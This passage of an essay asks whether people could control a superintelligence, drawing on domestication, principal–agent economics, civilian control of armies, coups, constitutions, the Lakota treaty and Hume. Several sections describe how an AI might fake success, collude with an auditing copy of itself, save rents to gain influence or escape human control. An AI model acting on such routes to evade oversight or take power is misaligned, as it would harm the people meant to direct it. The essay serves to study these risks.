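A superintelligence that cared for people might come to prefer those who were easy to care for, such as contented people who asked for little. It could influence their upbringing, their opinions or the drugs they took, and so get results much faster than Belyaev did by breeding. Parents also shape their children, but most want them to manage alone one day, whereas people have mostly bred pets to stay dependent. Hinton hopes that a maternal AI would want people to reach their full potential, which would have to include being able to disagree with it.

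### Thriving species and short lives

Measured by total weight, domestication has been very good for some species. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, estimates that livestock contain 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion, or about 60%, 36% and 4% of the total for mammals. There are now more than a billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

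The American writer Stephen Budiansky used such facts to defend domestication in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). He argued that some animals did better near human settlements, where they found food and protection, and that those that tolerated people left more offspring, so people did not simply capture and enslave wild animals. In his view, domestication was an evolutionary bargain that benefited both sides, and the animals that entered it have outlasted many that stayed wild.

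Budiansky is probably right that some animals, most likely dogs and cats, drew close to people before anyone set out to tame them. But a bargain usually benefits those bound by it, and this one mainly benefits the lineage rather than the individual animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks, though chickens can live for years.

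A population can stay large while many of its members are killed. If a farmer always keeps 20,000 chickens in a shed and replaces them every eight weeks, 6.5 flocks, or 130,000 birds, go to slaughter each year while the population never falls. Someone who counted only the birds alive on a given day would conclude that they were doing well.

Pets can show the reverse, where the individual is safe but leaves no descendants. A dog with appealing eyebrows may find a home quickly, but Kaminski and colleagues point out that this affects evolution only if its new owners let it breed. Often they can't, because many American states require shelters to have dogs and cats sterilised at or soon after adoption. The policy is meant to spare animals from being killed in shelters. By common estimates, American shelters killed more than 10 million animals a year in the early 1970s, and sterilisation is one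 of the main reasons the number has fallen since. The ASPCA, an American animal charity, estimates that shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024, roughly one in ten of those they took in. Some were too ill or dangerous to rehome, but others had simply lost the person who looked after them.

A promise that humanity will survive under superintelligence would do little to guarantee people's safety. An AI could keep the human population large and still treat individuals as replaceable. It could also give everyone now alive a long, comfortable life but decide that there should be no more children. To be safe, people would need protection as individuals, which no domestic species has had.

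### Why a dog is safer than a pig

Pigs learn quickly and are often said to be as clever as dogs, though such different animals are hard to rank. Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen (2021) taught four pigs to move a cursor on a screen by working a joystick with their snouts. American slaughterhouses nonetheless kill well over 100 million pigs a year, while federal law has banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food since 2018. The federal Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover animals raised for food.

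Rabbits make the comparison cleaner, because they are the same species with the same intelligence whether people keep them as pets, eat them or use them in laboratories. A change of category can also protect a whole species at once. In 2024, South Korea passed a law that bans the slaughter of dogs for food from 2027. The law followed a rise in the number of Koreans keeping dogs as pets, with no change in the dogs' intelligence.

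The distinction between pets and livestock partly reflects how close people live to the animals. Owners can see their pets' faces and hear their cries, while few people who eat pork ever hear a pig. This suggests that care prompted by signals of distress is limited, since the carer has to be near enough to notice them. People can extend concern to animals they never meet, as the European Union did when it banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. But that change came slowly, and farmers still send hens to slaughter when the birds lay fewer eggs.

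Hinton has a fair answer to much of this. He wants engineers to make an AI care about people more than about itself. Nobody designed humans to care about livestock, and few farmers have ever cared about their animals more than about themselves. Our concern for animals is a by-product of our concern for one another, and it competes with appetite, habit and cost. The treatment of livestock therefore shows what happens to the weak when the strong have other uses for them, which is a reason to want a caring AI.

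Pets are a more awkward example for Hinton, because their owners do care about them. That care depends on the animal staying in a category that people invented and can change, and the animal has no say in this. When an owner dies or moves house, a dog that was treated as family can end up in a shelter within a day. A superintelligence might likewise care deeply about "people" but decide for itself who counts as one.

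### Citizenship and the Shepherd Test

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they live in, so that their position no longer depends on human affection. They say people owe these animals membership because people brought them into human society and made them dependent on it. Membership would include a right to stay, medical care and a share in deciding how they live, and it would rule out eating them. Some other animal advocates would let domesticated species die out, because they regard dependence on humans as degrading. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that everyone depends on others, and that dependence becomes degrading when nobody takes the dependent individual's wishes seriously.

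Animals can't vote or argue in court, so they would take part through people who know them well and can interpret what they want. A cow might show by her behaviour which field or which companions she prefers. She would have more influence than a pet has, because people would have a duty to respond. But she would still rely on humans to pass the law, interpret her wishes and enforce the result. Humans could grant cows citizenship and later take it away, and the cows couldn't stop them. The proposal would work better for people under a superintelligence in one way, because people can say what they want, but someone would still have to make the superintelligence honour their rights.

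In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) of IBM Research draw on how humans have treated animals to propose a "Shepherd Test" of how a powerful AI treats weaker agents. As an example, they imagine a household robot instructed only to keep the home clean, safe and efficient. It shares the home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down, and a simulated pet that needs charging. Observers would see whether the household robot helped the others, restricted them or let them run down, and whether it could justify what it did.

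The test gives an AI four scores between 0 and 1 for how much it uses weaker agents for its own ends, controls them, cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and protects itself. To pass, the AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-protection, and reach a more moderate threshold on care. It should also be able to reflect on the ethics of its behaviour. A thoughtful farmer who was fond of his sheep but sent them to slaughter would pass, while Hinton's ideal AI mother would fail because she would not use her child for her own ends.

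This is odd for a safety test. Bouneffouf and colleagues call the threshold "potentially dangerous", which suggests that a pass is a warning. But they also write that an AI that passed would recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid them, which would make a pass reassuring. Their scores can't support both readings, because an AI could score highly on control and use by domesticating the agents under it.

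Their underlying idea is more useful than their pass mark. How an AI treats weaker agents when nothing forces it to be kind is some evidence of how it would treat people once they were weaker too. People treat their dogs much better than they treat pigs, which suggests testing an AI with several kinds of weaker agent, including some that are neither appealing nor useful.

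## Owners, voters and ministers who direct experts and armies

People can direct others who know far more than they do, using means that farm animals lack, such as lawsuits and elections. A patient who never studied biology can choose her surgeon and sue him for a careless operation. Voters who could not run a power station elect the politicians who regulate it, and a defence minister who has never fired a gun can dismiss a general. If these are cases of people directing more intelligent people, Hinton has overlooked many examples, and people might be able to control a superintelligence whether or not it cared about them.

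### Paying for work the owner cannot judge

Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work, which is often why the principal hired him, and he has interests of his own. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained how this costs the principal money. A manager who owns all of a company loses a full dollar when he spends a company dollar on a grander office. If he sells 90% of the shares, the same dollar costs him ten cents, so he is more likely to spend it. The new shareholders can pay someone to watch him, but beyond some point the watching costs more than the waste it prevents.

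Three years later the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström studied how to pay an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. The principal can reward results, but results also depend on luck. Holmström showed that any measurement that carries information about the agent's effort can improve the contract.

Suppose an owner gains 100 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project has a 0.4 chance of success if her manager makes little effort and a 0.8 chance if he works hard, but he dislikes the extra effort as much as he would dislike losing 10. If she pays him only a fixed wage, he has no reason to work hard, so she can expect 0.4 × 100 = 40 before paying his wage.

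If she adds a bonus *b* for success, he can expect 0.8*b* − 10 from working hard and 0.4*b* from coasting. Hard work pays him better when

*0.8b − 10 > 0.4b*

which is when *b* is above 25. At exactly 25 he gains 10 either way, and a slightly larger bonus would tip him towards hard work. The owner can then expect about 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60. She has gained 20 without understanding the work, because she only has to recognise success when she sees it.

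She still loses money because she can't see whether the manager is working. If she could, she could pay him 10 for his effort and keep 70 of the expected 80. The 10 she loses goes to the manager, a gain economists call an agency rent.

The arrangement fails if the manager can fake success, perhaps by altering the accounts, at a cost to himself of 2. Faking earns him 25 − 2 = 23, more than twice what he gets from working hard. The owner then always pays the bonus, though the project succeeds only 40% of the time, so she can expect 40 − 25 = 15.

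| Arrangement | What the manager does | Manager's expected gain | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Coasts | 0 | 40 |
| Bonus of 25 | Works hard | 10 | 60 |
| Bonus of 25, success easy to fake | Fakes success | 23 | 15 |

The owner would now do better to offer no bonus. A larger one would not help, because faking earns *b* − 2 and hard work earns 0.8*b* − 10. The advantage of faking is 0.2*b* + 8, which grows with the bonus.

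### Audits, rivals and complaints

An owner who suspects faking can pay for audits. Suppose an audit exposes a fake with probability *q*, and the manager then loses both his bonus and his job, which is worth *F* to him. Faking now earns him 25(1 − *q*) − 2 − *qF* on average, so hard work is the better choice when

*q > 13/(25 + F)*

If he has only the bonus to lose, auditors must catch more than 52% of fakes. If he could also lose a job worth 40 to him, they need to catch only a little over 20%. The audits are worthwhile if they cost the owner less than the 20 she gains from his hard work.

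A more intelligent agent would probably be harder to catch, which would lower *q*. If auditors caught only one fake in 20, losing his job would have to cost the manager more than 235, over nine times the bonus. If nobody could dismiss or punish him, *F* would be zero however good the auditors were.

Dismissing an expert or a government takes little knowledge. Voters who know no economics can remove a government if they have become poorer under it, although they may be punishing it for a drought or a foreign recession. Rivals can supply some of the knowledge a principal lacks. A patient can ask a second surgeon whether she needs an operation, and an opposition party employs economists to find fault with the government's budget. This check fails if the rivals collude. Two surgeons who share a clinic's profits, for example, may both recommend an unnecessary operation.

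People harmed by an agent can also complain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators check a sample of an agency's work for misconduct. With a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups the means to object, then step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, and that critics who saw few patrols wrongly concluded that Congress was neglecting oversight.

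Political scientists were still arguing about this ten years later. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) reports that some assumed expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounted to giving it up. Others pointed to how much oversight legislators carried out and assumed that it was enough. Fire alarms work only if somebody notices the harm and knows whom to blame. People who live beside a chemical plant will complain about a foul smell but may never connect it with a cancer 20 years later. An agent whose pay depends on complaints also has a reason to prevent the complaints rather than the harm.

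Contracts also leave much unsaid. A buyer and a farmer may agree on a price for peas without settling what happens if the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such contracts can work because law and custom fill the gaps. A farmer who delivered rotten peas would be unlikely to win a dispute by arguing that the contract didn't forbid them. An AI would need some way to draw on law and custom when its instructions didn't cover a case, and a reason to do so even when it preferred not to.

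### When the agent has the weapons

Police can remove a sacked manager who refuses to leave his office, but an army that refuses orders may be stronger than any police force. The American political scientist Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, nonetheless treats soldiers as agents and the civilian government as their principal. In his theory, soldiers weigh how likely civilians are to catch and punish them for disobeying before they decide whether to obey. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, explains that civilians in turn decide how closely to watch the soldiers, and are likely to watch less closely when doing so is more burdensome.

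Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, examined two American generals who defied their presidents. Douglas MacArthur publicly opposed Harry Truman's limits on the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. MacArthur gave up his command, though huge crowds welcomed him home. In late 1992 and early 1993 Colin Powell, the country's most senior officer, resisted Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Clinton settled for a compromise, and Powell stayed in office until he retired. The political scientist Michael Desch held that civilian control is weakest when a country faces the least threat, according to *Agency Theory*, another review of Feaver's work. Powell's case fits this theory, because he resisted Clinton just after the Cold War ended.

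Truman could dismiss MacArthur because no general is powerful by himself. To defy the order, MacArthur would have needed thousands of officers and soldiers to follow him instead of the president, and each would have risked prison if the others held back. When most soldiers expect the rest to obey the civilians, each is safest obeying too.

Fear of punishment probably isn't the whole explanation. Feaver and Kohn (2021) write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that most American generals and admirals support the principle of civilian control but have thought little about how it works. If so, many of them obey because they think they should, without calculating whether they could get away with disobeying. *Principled Agents* (2017) similarly adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's theory. Officers who obey on principle give some support to Hinton's idea that a stronger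 party's own values can restrain it. But they are restrained by a belief in obedience, and Hinton thinks obedience will not last in a superintelligence.

Civilian control still fails often. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Plotters who attempted a coup succeeded 54% of the time.

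The political scientists Powell and Thyne began a second count in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They include only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or others within the state to unseat the sitting leader, and they call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, uses their data to count 245 leaders removed between 1950 and 2024. The world's countries have together existed for more than 12,000 years since 1950, so there has been about one successful coup for every 50 years of a country's life. But coups cluster heavily, and many countries have had none.

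Both counts include coups in which soldiers overthrew other soldiers, so neither measures exactly how often civilians lose control. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025. In one, officers in Burkina Faso removed a lieutenant-colonel who had seized power eight months earlier.

Niger shows why rulers keep rival armed forces and why those forces can't be relied on to protect them. In July 2023 members of the presidential guard overthrew the elected president they were supposed to protect, and their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took his place. In August 2026 other soldiers turned on Tchiani, in what allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls his most significant challenge yet. The same guard saved him with help from Russian paramilitaries, according to allAfrica's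 *Au pays* (2026).

Once soldiers hold power, civilians have few ways to get it back. Mali's officers promised elections for February 2024 and then postponed them indefinitely. In July 2025 their leader approved a law that gave him a five-year term, which he can renew without a vote.

Armies can overthrow the governments they serve, and in some countries they do so repeatedly. In others, soldiers have obeyed civilians for generations although they could easily overpower them. This is better evidence for lasting control over a stronger party than the example of a mother and baby, because a minister can order soldiers to do something they think unwise. But soldiers are no more intelligent than ministers on average, so the example involves only a gap in power.

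### Slavery and organised force

Slavery, a counterexample in the letters by Withers and Burt, is also a case where power did not depend on greater intelligence. Burt argued that any difference in intelligence between oppressors and the people they oppress does not affect whether the oppression succeeds.

History largely supports his view. In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, held about half a million enslaved people and 30,000 white colonists. The colonists were not cleverer than the people they enslaved, but they had weapons, a militia, courts that upheld their claims and a European state that could send troops. They could also act together, while enslaved people who tried to do so risked torture and death.

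Slaveholders did, however, take the abilities of enslaved people seriously. In 1830 North Carolina banned teaching enslaved people to read and write, on the ground that it encouraged rebellion. The law suggests that slaveholders could rule people of equal intelligence only by limiting what they learned and whom they could organise with. Even these limits failed in Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people rose in 1791 and by 1804 had defeated a French army and founded an independent state.

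Slavery does not refute the version of Hinton's claim about control by the "much" less intelligent. Some slaveholders were surely less intelligent than some of the people they enslaved, but the two groups were equally intelligent overall. Slavery is also not an example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one, since the slaveholders had more power in nearly every case.

Burt's point implies that an AI could outwit people without immediately overpowering them. People own the data centres, power stations and weapons, and might use them to control machines cleverer than themselves for some time. But rule by force gives those under it a strong reason to escape, and it lasts only while the rulers can stop them from gaining power. An AI much more intelligent than people would be better at finding ways to gain power than anyone in Saint-Domingue was.

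### Whether cleverer agents are more dangerous

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) doubts that intelligence makes agents harder to manage. He was replying to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described how people might gradually lose control of AI. Christiano expected AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, instead of what people really want. A police force run this way might reduce complaints and make people feel safe without protecting them. Eventually, systems that sought influence for themselves might take over.

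Hanson treated this as a prediction about agents, which economists had studied at length. He accepted that more capable AI might collect larger agency rents, but thought these would plausibly grow in line with the value of the AI's work, so people would lose more to their agents and still be better off. Researchers had found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and the ability of agents to coordinate. But they had "not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". He added that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, and that their models typically produce only modest losses.

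The worked example shows why we can conclude less from perfect rationality than Hanson suggests. The manager was perfectly rational and always chose the most profitable option for himself, but the owner's expected gain fell from 60 to 15 because the manager acquired a new option. In most such models, the economist lists everything the agent can do, and the principal knows the list. Outside the models, being intelligent often means thinking of an option that nobody had listed.

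Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson raised a similar objection in 2020, after searching the literature and consulting economists who study contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. If hardly anyone has modelled this gap in rationality, the lack of evidence that it is dangerous means little. They also pointed out that economists typically assume a court will enforce the contract. A superintelligence might be beyond a court's reach, and its owner might be unable to replace it, in which case she could not threaten to dismiss it.

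Carlier and Davidson did not conclude that the theory supports Christiano. He told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI systems could save ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence, much as an employee could save his wages, buy a gun and shoot his employer. Economists study how much agents are paid but say little about what they do with the money. Carlier and Davidson also thought rents might stay low because AIs are easy to copy and might compete with one another. They expected people to stop using AIs if they could not enforce agreements with them. But people might discover the problem only after an AI had become too powerful to stop.

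Hanson answered that anyone can attack a theory's assumptions in this way, and he thinks people who consider AI a special case should have to show why. That demand is reasonable for an AI that its developer can still retrain or withdraw, but less reasonable for a superintelligence that nobody can punish or replace, because the conditions behind the reassuring results no longer hold.

He also asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage a kingdom. He suspected that the child would usually do better with a more capable agent. English history has examples on both sides. Henry III became king in 1216, at nine, during a civil war. His regent, William Marshal, was an exceptionally able soldier and won the war. Edward V was 12 when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who governed as his protector, took the throne within three months,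 and the boy disappeared in the Tower of London.

Two cases are too few to show whether child rulers fare worse than adult ones, and ministers and generals have overthrown plenty of adult kings. But Henry and Edward both had capable protectors, and their fates differed because of what those men wanted and what they could get away with. Marshal's ability helped Henry because Marshal was loyal, while more ability would only have made Richard more dangerous to Edward.

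### What governments need people for

Governments and companies may serve people partly because they depend on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence protects people as much as votes or laws do, and that AI could end it. They say people could lose control without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies therefore make what people want to buy. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make things for people who live on wages.

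States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need is one reason governments extended schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will arrest his opponents, and police can refuse. Police and soldiers also come from the population, so a government that treats people too badly risks turning its own forces against it. Automated police and weapons would remove both restraints.

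The closest existing comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Political scientists call this a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states answer less to their people, but the comparison supports them only in part. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Kuwait gives its citizens free healthcare and charges them no income tax, although its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Kuwaitis have kept a good deal of safety with little control over their government. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so none shows what a government would do if it needed nobody.

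Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, because need can't explain all of the protection that the weak receive. Many governments spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work and would make poor soldiers. Part of the reason is that retired people vote and younger people expect to grow old themselves, but many workers also support pensions because they care about their parents.

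*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well for a time on income from shares or government payments. But those people would depend on laws that protected their property and payments, and would have less and less power to defend those laws.

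If Kulveit's team is even partly right, institutions are less reassuring than they look. They have protected people whose labour and consent the powerful needed, and a superintelligence might need neither. Whatever its weaknesses, Hinton's model, unlike most institutional protections, addresses the case where people are useless to the stronger party, because the mother protects a baby that can do nothing for her.

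### Gaps between people and the gap with a superintelligence

Experts surpass the people who direct them by less than their titles suggest. A chemist may know far more chemistry than the minister who funds her laboratory, but he could have learned some chemistry, and he may be better at budgeting or judging whether someone is lying. Hinton expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything, including the skills they use to supervise others. An expert also has only one body, needs an income and fears prison, while software can run as many copies and may not need food or freedom.

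A principal also rarely faces an expert alone. A patient who sues her surgeon relies on other surgeons to testify, and Truman could dismiss MacArthur because another general was ready to take over. People as able as the expert do most of the checking, and the principal decides whom to believe. So a less intelligent person can direct a more intelligent one with help from others as intelligent as the expert. This refutes Hinton's remark that mother and baby are "the only model we have". But we can't infer from these cases whether people could direct an agent that no human could match.

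Other AIs might check an AI manager, as a second surgeon checks the first. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual methods of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret, so people would need a new method. An AI auditor could keep up with an AI manager and perhaps understand it. But it might be less independent than a surgeon from another hospital, who has a separate career and reputation. If the auditor and manager were copies of one model, they would probably have the same goals, so the auditor might share the fault it was supposed to find.

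An owner with an AI manager and an AI auditor would therefore have two agents she could not judge. If they wanted different things and each gained by exposing the other, she could learn a good deal from their disagreements. If they always agreed, she would not know whether both were honest or both were cheating her.

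## Constitutions that bind the stronger party

An owner can dismiss a dishonest manager because courts and police will back her. A king or president may command the police himself, and no one above him can dismiss him. Yet in many countries rulers leave office when they lose an election and obey judges who have no soldiers. They usually do this under a constitution, a set of rules about who may use power and what they may not do with it. If such rules can restrain someone strong enough to break them, people might write some for a superintelligence while they can still insist on them.

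Written rules alone do not restrain the stronger party. Joseph Stalin's 1936 constitution promised Soviet citizens freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. Over the next two years, his police shot nearly 700,000 people.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

The political scientist Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that limits on a ruler last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler does better by keeping them than by breaking them. In his model, a sovereign can defeat either of two groups of citizens alone but not both together. The sovereign chooses whether to respect everyone's rights or violate one group's, and each group then decides whether to resist. A violation fails only if both groups resist, in which case the sovereign loses power.

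The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Weingast. While the sovereign stays within the limits, he has 2 and each group has 8. If he breaches them, he takes 3 from the victim. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not it succeeds.

| Response to a breach against A | Sovereign | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Only A resists | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Only B resists | 5 | 5 | 7 |
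| Neither resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |

If the sovereign expects both groups to resist, he keeps the limits, because he gets 2 by keeping them and 0 by breaking them. If he expects either group not to resist, he breaks them and gets 5. A will resist if B does, because it then gets 7 instead of the 5 it gets by not resisting, but resisting alone would leave it with 4. A's safety therefore depends on B, which has lost nothing and is better off by 1 if it doesn't resist.

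B has a reason to help A only if B may need help itself. Suppose A will abandon B later if B abandons A now. By standing aside, B saves 1 today but risks losing 3 later, so it should resist if it thinks the chance that the sovereign will target it next is more than one in three. The sovereign can make B less likely to resist by sharing what he takes. If he gives B 1 of the 3, B gains 2 by standing aside and should resist only if it puts the chance above two in three. The sovereign still ends up with 4 instead of 2.

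The groups also have to agree on what counts as a breach, since a tax that A considers robbery may seem reasonable to B. A written constitution helps. If it says that the ruler may not tax without an assembly's consent and he does so anyway, both groups can see that he has broken the rule, and each can expect the other to see it. Weingast therefore treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens.

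Now suppose that A loses its weapons and money and can no longer resist effectively. If nobody takes A's place, B cannot stop the sovereign alone, and both groups lose their protection. But if a third group, C, has become as strong as A used to be, B and C can protect each other. They could also stop the sovereign from robbing A, but each would lose 1 by doing so, and A could never help them in return. The sovereign can therefore rob A while respecting everyone else's rights, even though A still has the same rights under the constitution.

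Hinton's suggestion that other AIs would restrain a rogue one has the same weakness. AIs of similar strength might hold one another to a set of rules, as B and C do, and leave people in A's position. Hanson has argued that AIs might respect people's property anyway, because they would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing people would weaken that law. That could work if the AIs found it hard to make an exception for people, but humans have made such exceptions easily. Courts in the American South before 1865 protected slaveholders' property while denying that enslaved people could own anything.

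### England after 1688

Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep his Catholic brother from the throne, and their Tory rivals mostly supported him. The brother became king in 1685 as James II and soon threatened the Tories' own offices and their church. Leaders from both parties then invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed James's offences and banned taxation and peacetime standing armies without Parliament's consent.

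In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that government borrowing showed the new limits on the crown had held. Charles I had forced wealthy subjects to lend him money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt. After 1688 Parliament controlled the taxes that paid the interest, so a king who cheated his lenders risked a fight with the people who voted his income. Lending was voluntary, yet the government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% by the 1730s.

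On this account, the king gained from being bound. William needed money to fight France, and lenders trusted him with more because he could not easily refuse to repay them.

Later historians have doubted how much the revolution changed. Gregory Clark (1996) found no shift around 1688 in the returns on English land, though investors should have accepted lower returns if property had suddenly become safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest on government debt stayed high and unstable for decades and rose in wartime, so the new institutions can't have reassured lenders at once. David Stasavage argued that borrowing was cheaper when the Whigs, who had closer ties to the government's creditors, controlled Parliament. His argument weakens the case for the documents of 1689 but fits Weingast's theory well, because it suggests that lenders were safest when those in power shared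 their interests.

Even if North and Weingast were right, English kings were never stronger than all their subjects together. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and its supporters executed him in 1649. A constitution enforced by subjects' power to overthrow their ruler can restrain a ruler who is stronger than any one group, but not one who is stronger than everybody else combined, as Hinton expects a superintelligence to be.

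### How long constitutions last

Even among humans, most constitutions do not last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied those written since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if more groups helped make them, if they were easier to amend, and if they were more detailed. These findings fit Weingast's theory, because a group with a stake in the rules has a reason to defend them, and detailed rules make a breach easier to recognise.

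However, a constitution can last without rulers obeying it, as Stalin's did for 41 years. People can also keep most of their rights when a short-lived constitution is replaced, as the French did in 1958.

The finding about amendment complicates any plan to bind a superintelligence permanently. Amendment helps a constitution survive partly because it lets the parties change the terms when the balance of power shifts. If people kept getting weaker, each new set of terms would probably be worse for them.

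### The Lakota after they lost their leverage

The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Lakota, a people of the northern Great Plains, shows what can happen to fixed terms when one side grows weaker. From 1866 the Lakota and their allies fought to close the Bozeman Trail, which crossed their hunting grounds on the way to the Montana goldfields. That December they killed all 81 men in a force sent from one of the army's forts. The government decided the trail was not worth defending. In the treaty, it agreed to abandon the forts and reserve a large territory for the Lakota, including the Black Hills. It also promised that no later sale of this land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

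The Lakota had won these terms because they could make war expensive and could feed themselves by hunting bison. Both advantages were gone by the early 1880s. An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and miners moved in. The Lakota refused to sell the hills. In June 1876 they and their allies defeated George Custer at the Little Bighorn, but the army came back in greater numbers. Meanwhile, commercial hunters were wiping out the herds. In August 1876, Congress refused the Lakota further rations until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed the agreement to do so, and Congress took the land in 1877 anyway.

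In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century of interest, more than $100 million in all. The Lakota and the other Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. The treaty kept some value after the Lakota had lost the means to enforce it, but only because the stronger side's judges took it seriously. We can't infer from one case how often this happens. But the treaty's words were the same in 1877 as in 1868, so we can distinguish the wording of the promise from the power behind it.

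### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had explained more than a century earlier why such a promise might fail. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he meant chiefly the rules that protect property and promises. He tested this by imagining conditions in which these rules would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than enough, nobody would need property. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would ask for a binding promise, because the other person would already want to help. Hume thought families came close to this. At the opposite extreme, shipwrecked people would seize whatever they needed to survive. Justice is useful in the ordinary conditions in between, where goods are limited and people are partly selfish.

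He then imagined a species living among us that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would own things only with our permission, and "our compassion and kindness" would be their only protection.

Hume predicted that the strong would not develop rules of justice towards creatures who could not resist them. He also made a moral claim, that the strong would do these creatures no injustice by taking what they had. Someone who finds the moral claim repellent may still fear that the prediction is right.

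The prediction is the most fundamental objection to relying on a contract with a superintelligence. Better drafting can fix unclear terms and better auditors can catch more cheating, but neither helps if the stronger party no longer has a reason to keep any agreement. Hume's creatures can reason too, so people could not protect themselves just by understanding what they were losing and arguing well against it.

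Hume's examples show that weakness is partly a matter of judgement and that force is not the only kind of leverage. He wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Native Americans as people do to animals, and that they had then abandoned humanity as well as justice. So gentle treatment may fail along with justice. He also thought, patronisingly, that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women could usually break up this alliance by charm and persuasion. A baby also has influence without force, if the adult who hears it is disposed to care.

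*Hume on Resentment* notes that these creatures could obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, yet would have no part in the conventions that create rights. Hume seems to assume that conventions cannot protect those who did not help make them. But legislators protect animals from cruelty even though no animal helped write the law. The powerful can therefore make rules that benefit the powerless, if they want to.

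### Nussbaum's reply

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this point in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that the social contract tradition assumes the people who choose a society's rules are the same people the rules are for. If justice is a bargain among rough equals who each expect to gain, it leaves out anyone who cannot bargain or who costs more to support than they produce. She discusses Sesha Kittay, a woman with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities who needs help with nearly everything. On Hume's view, others would owe Sesha kindness but not justice.

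Nussbaum answers that Sesha's claim on others comes from her dignity, not from anything she could offer or threaten. A just society must give each person a fair chance of certain basic goods, including life, health and relationships. Nussbaum extends a similar argument to animals.

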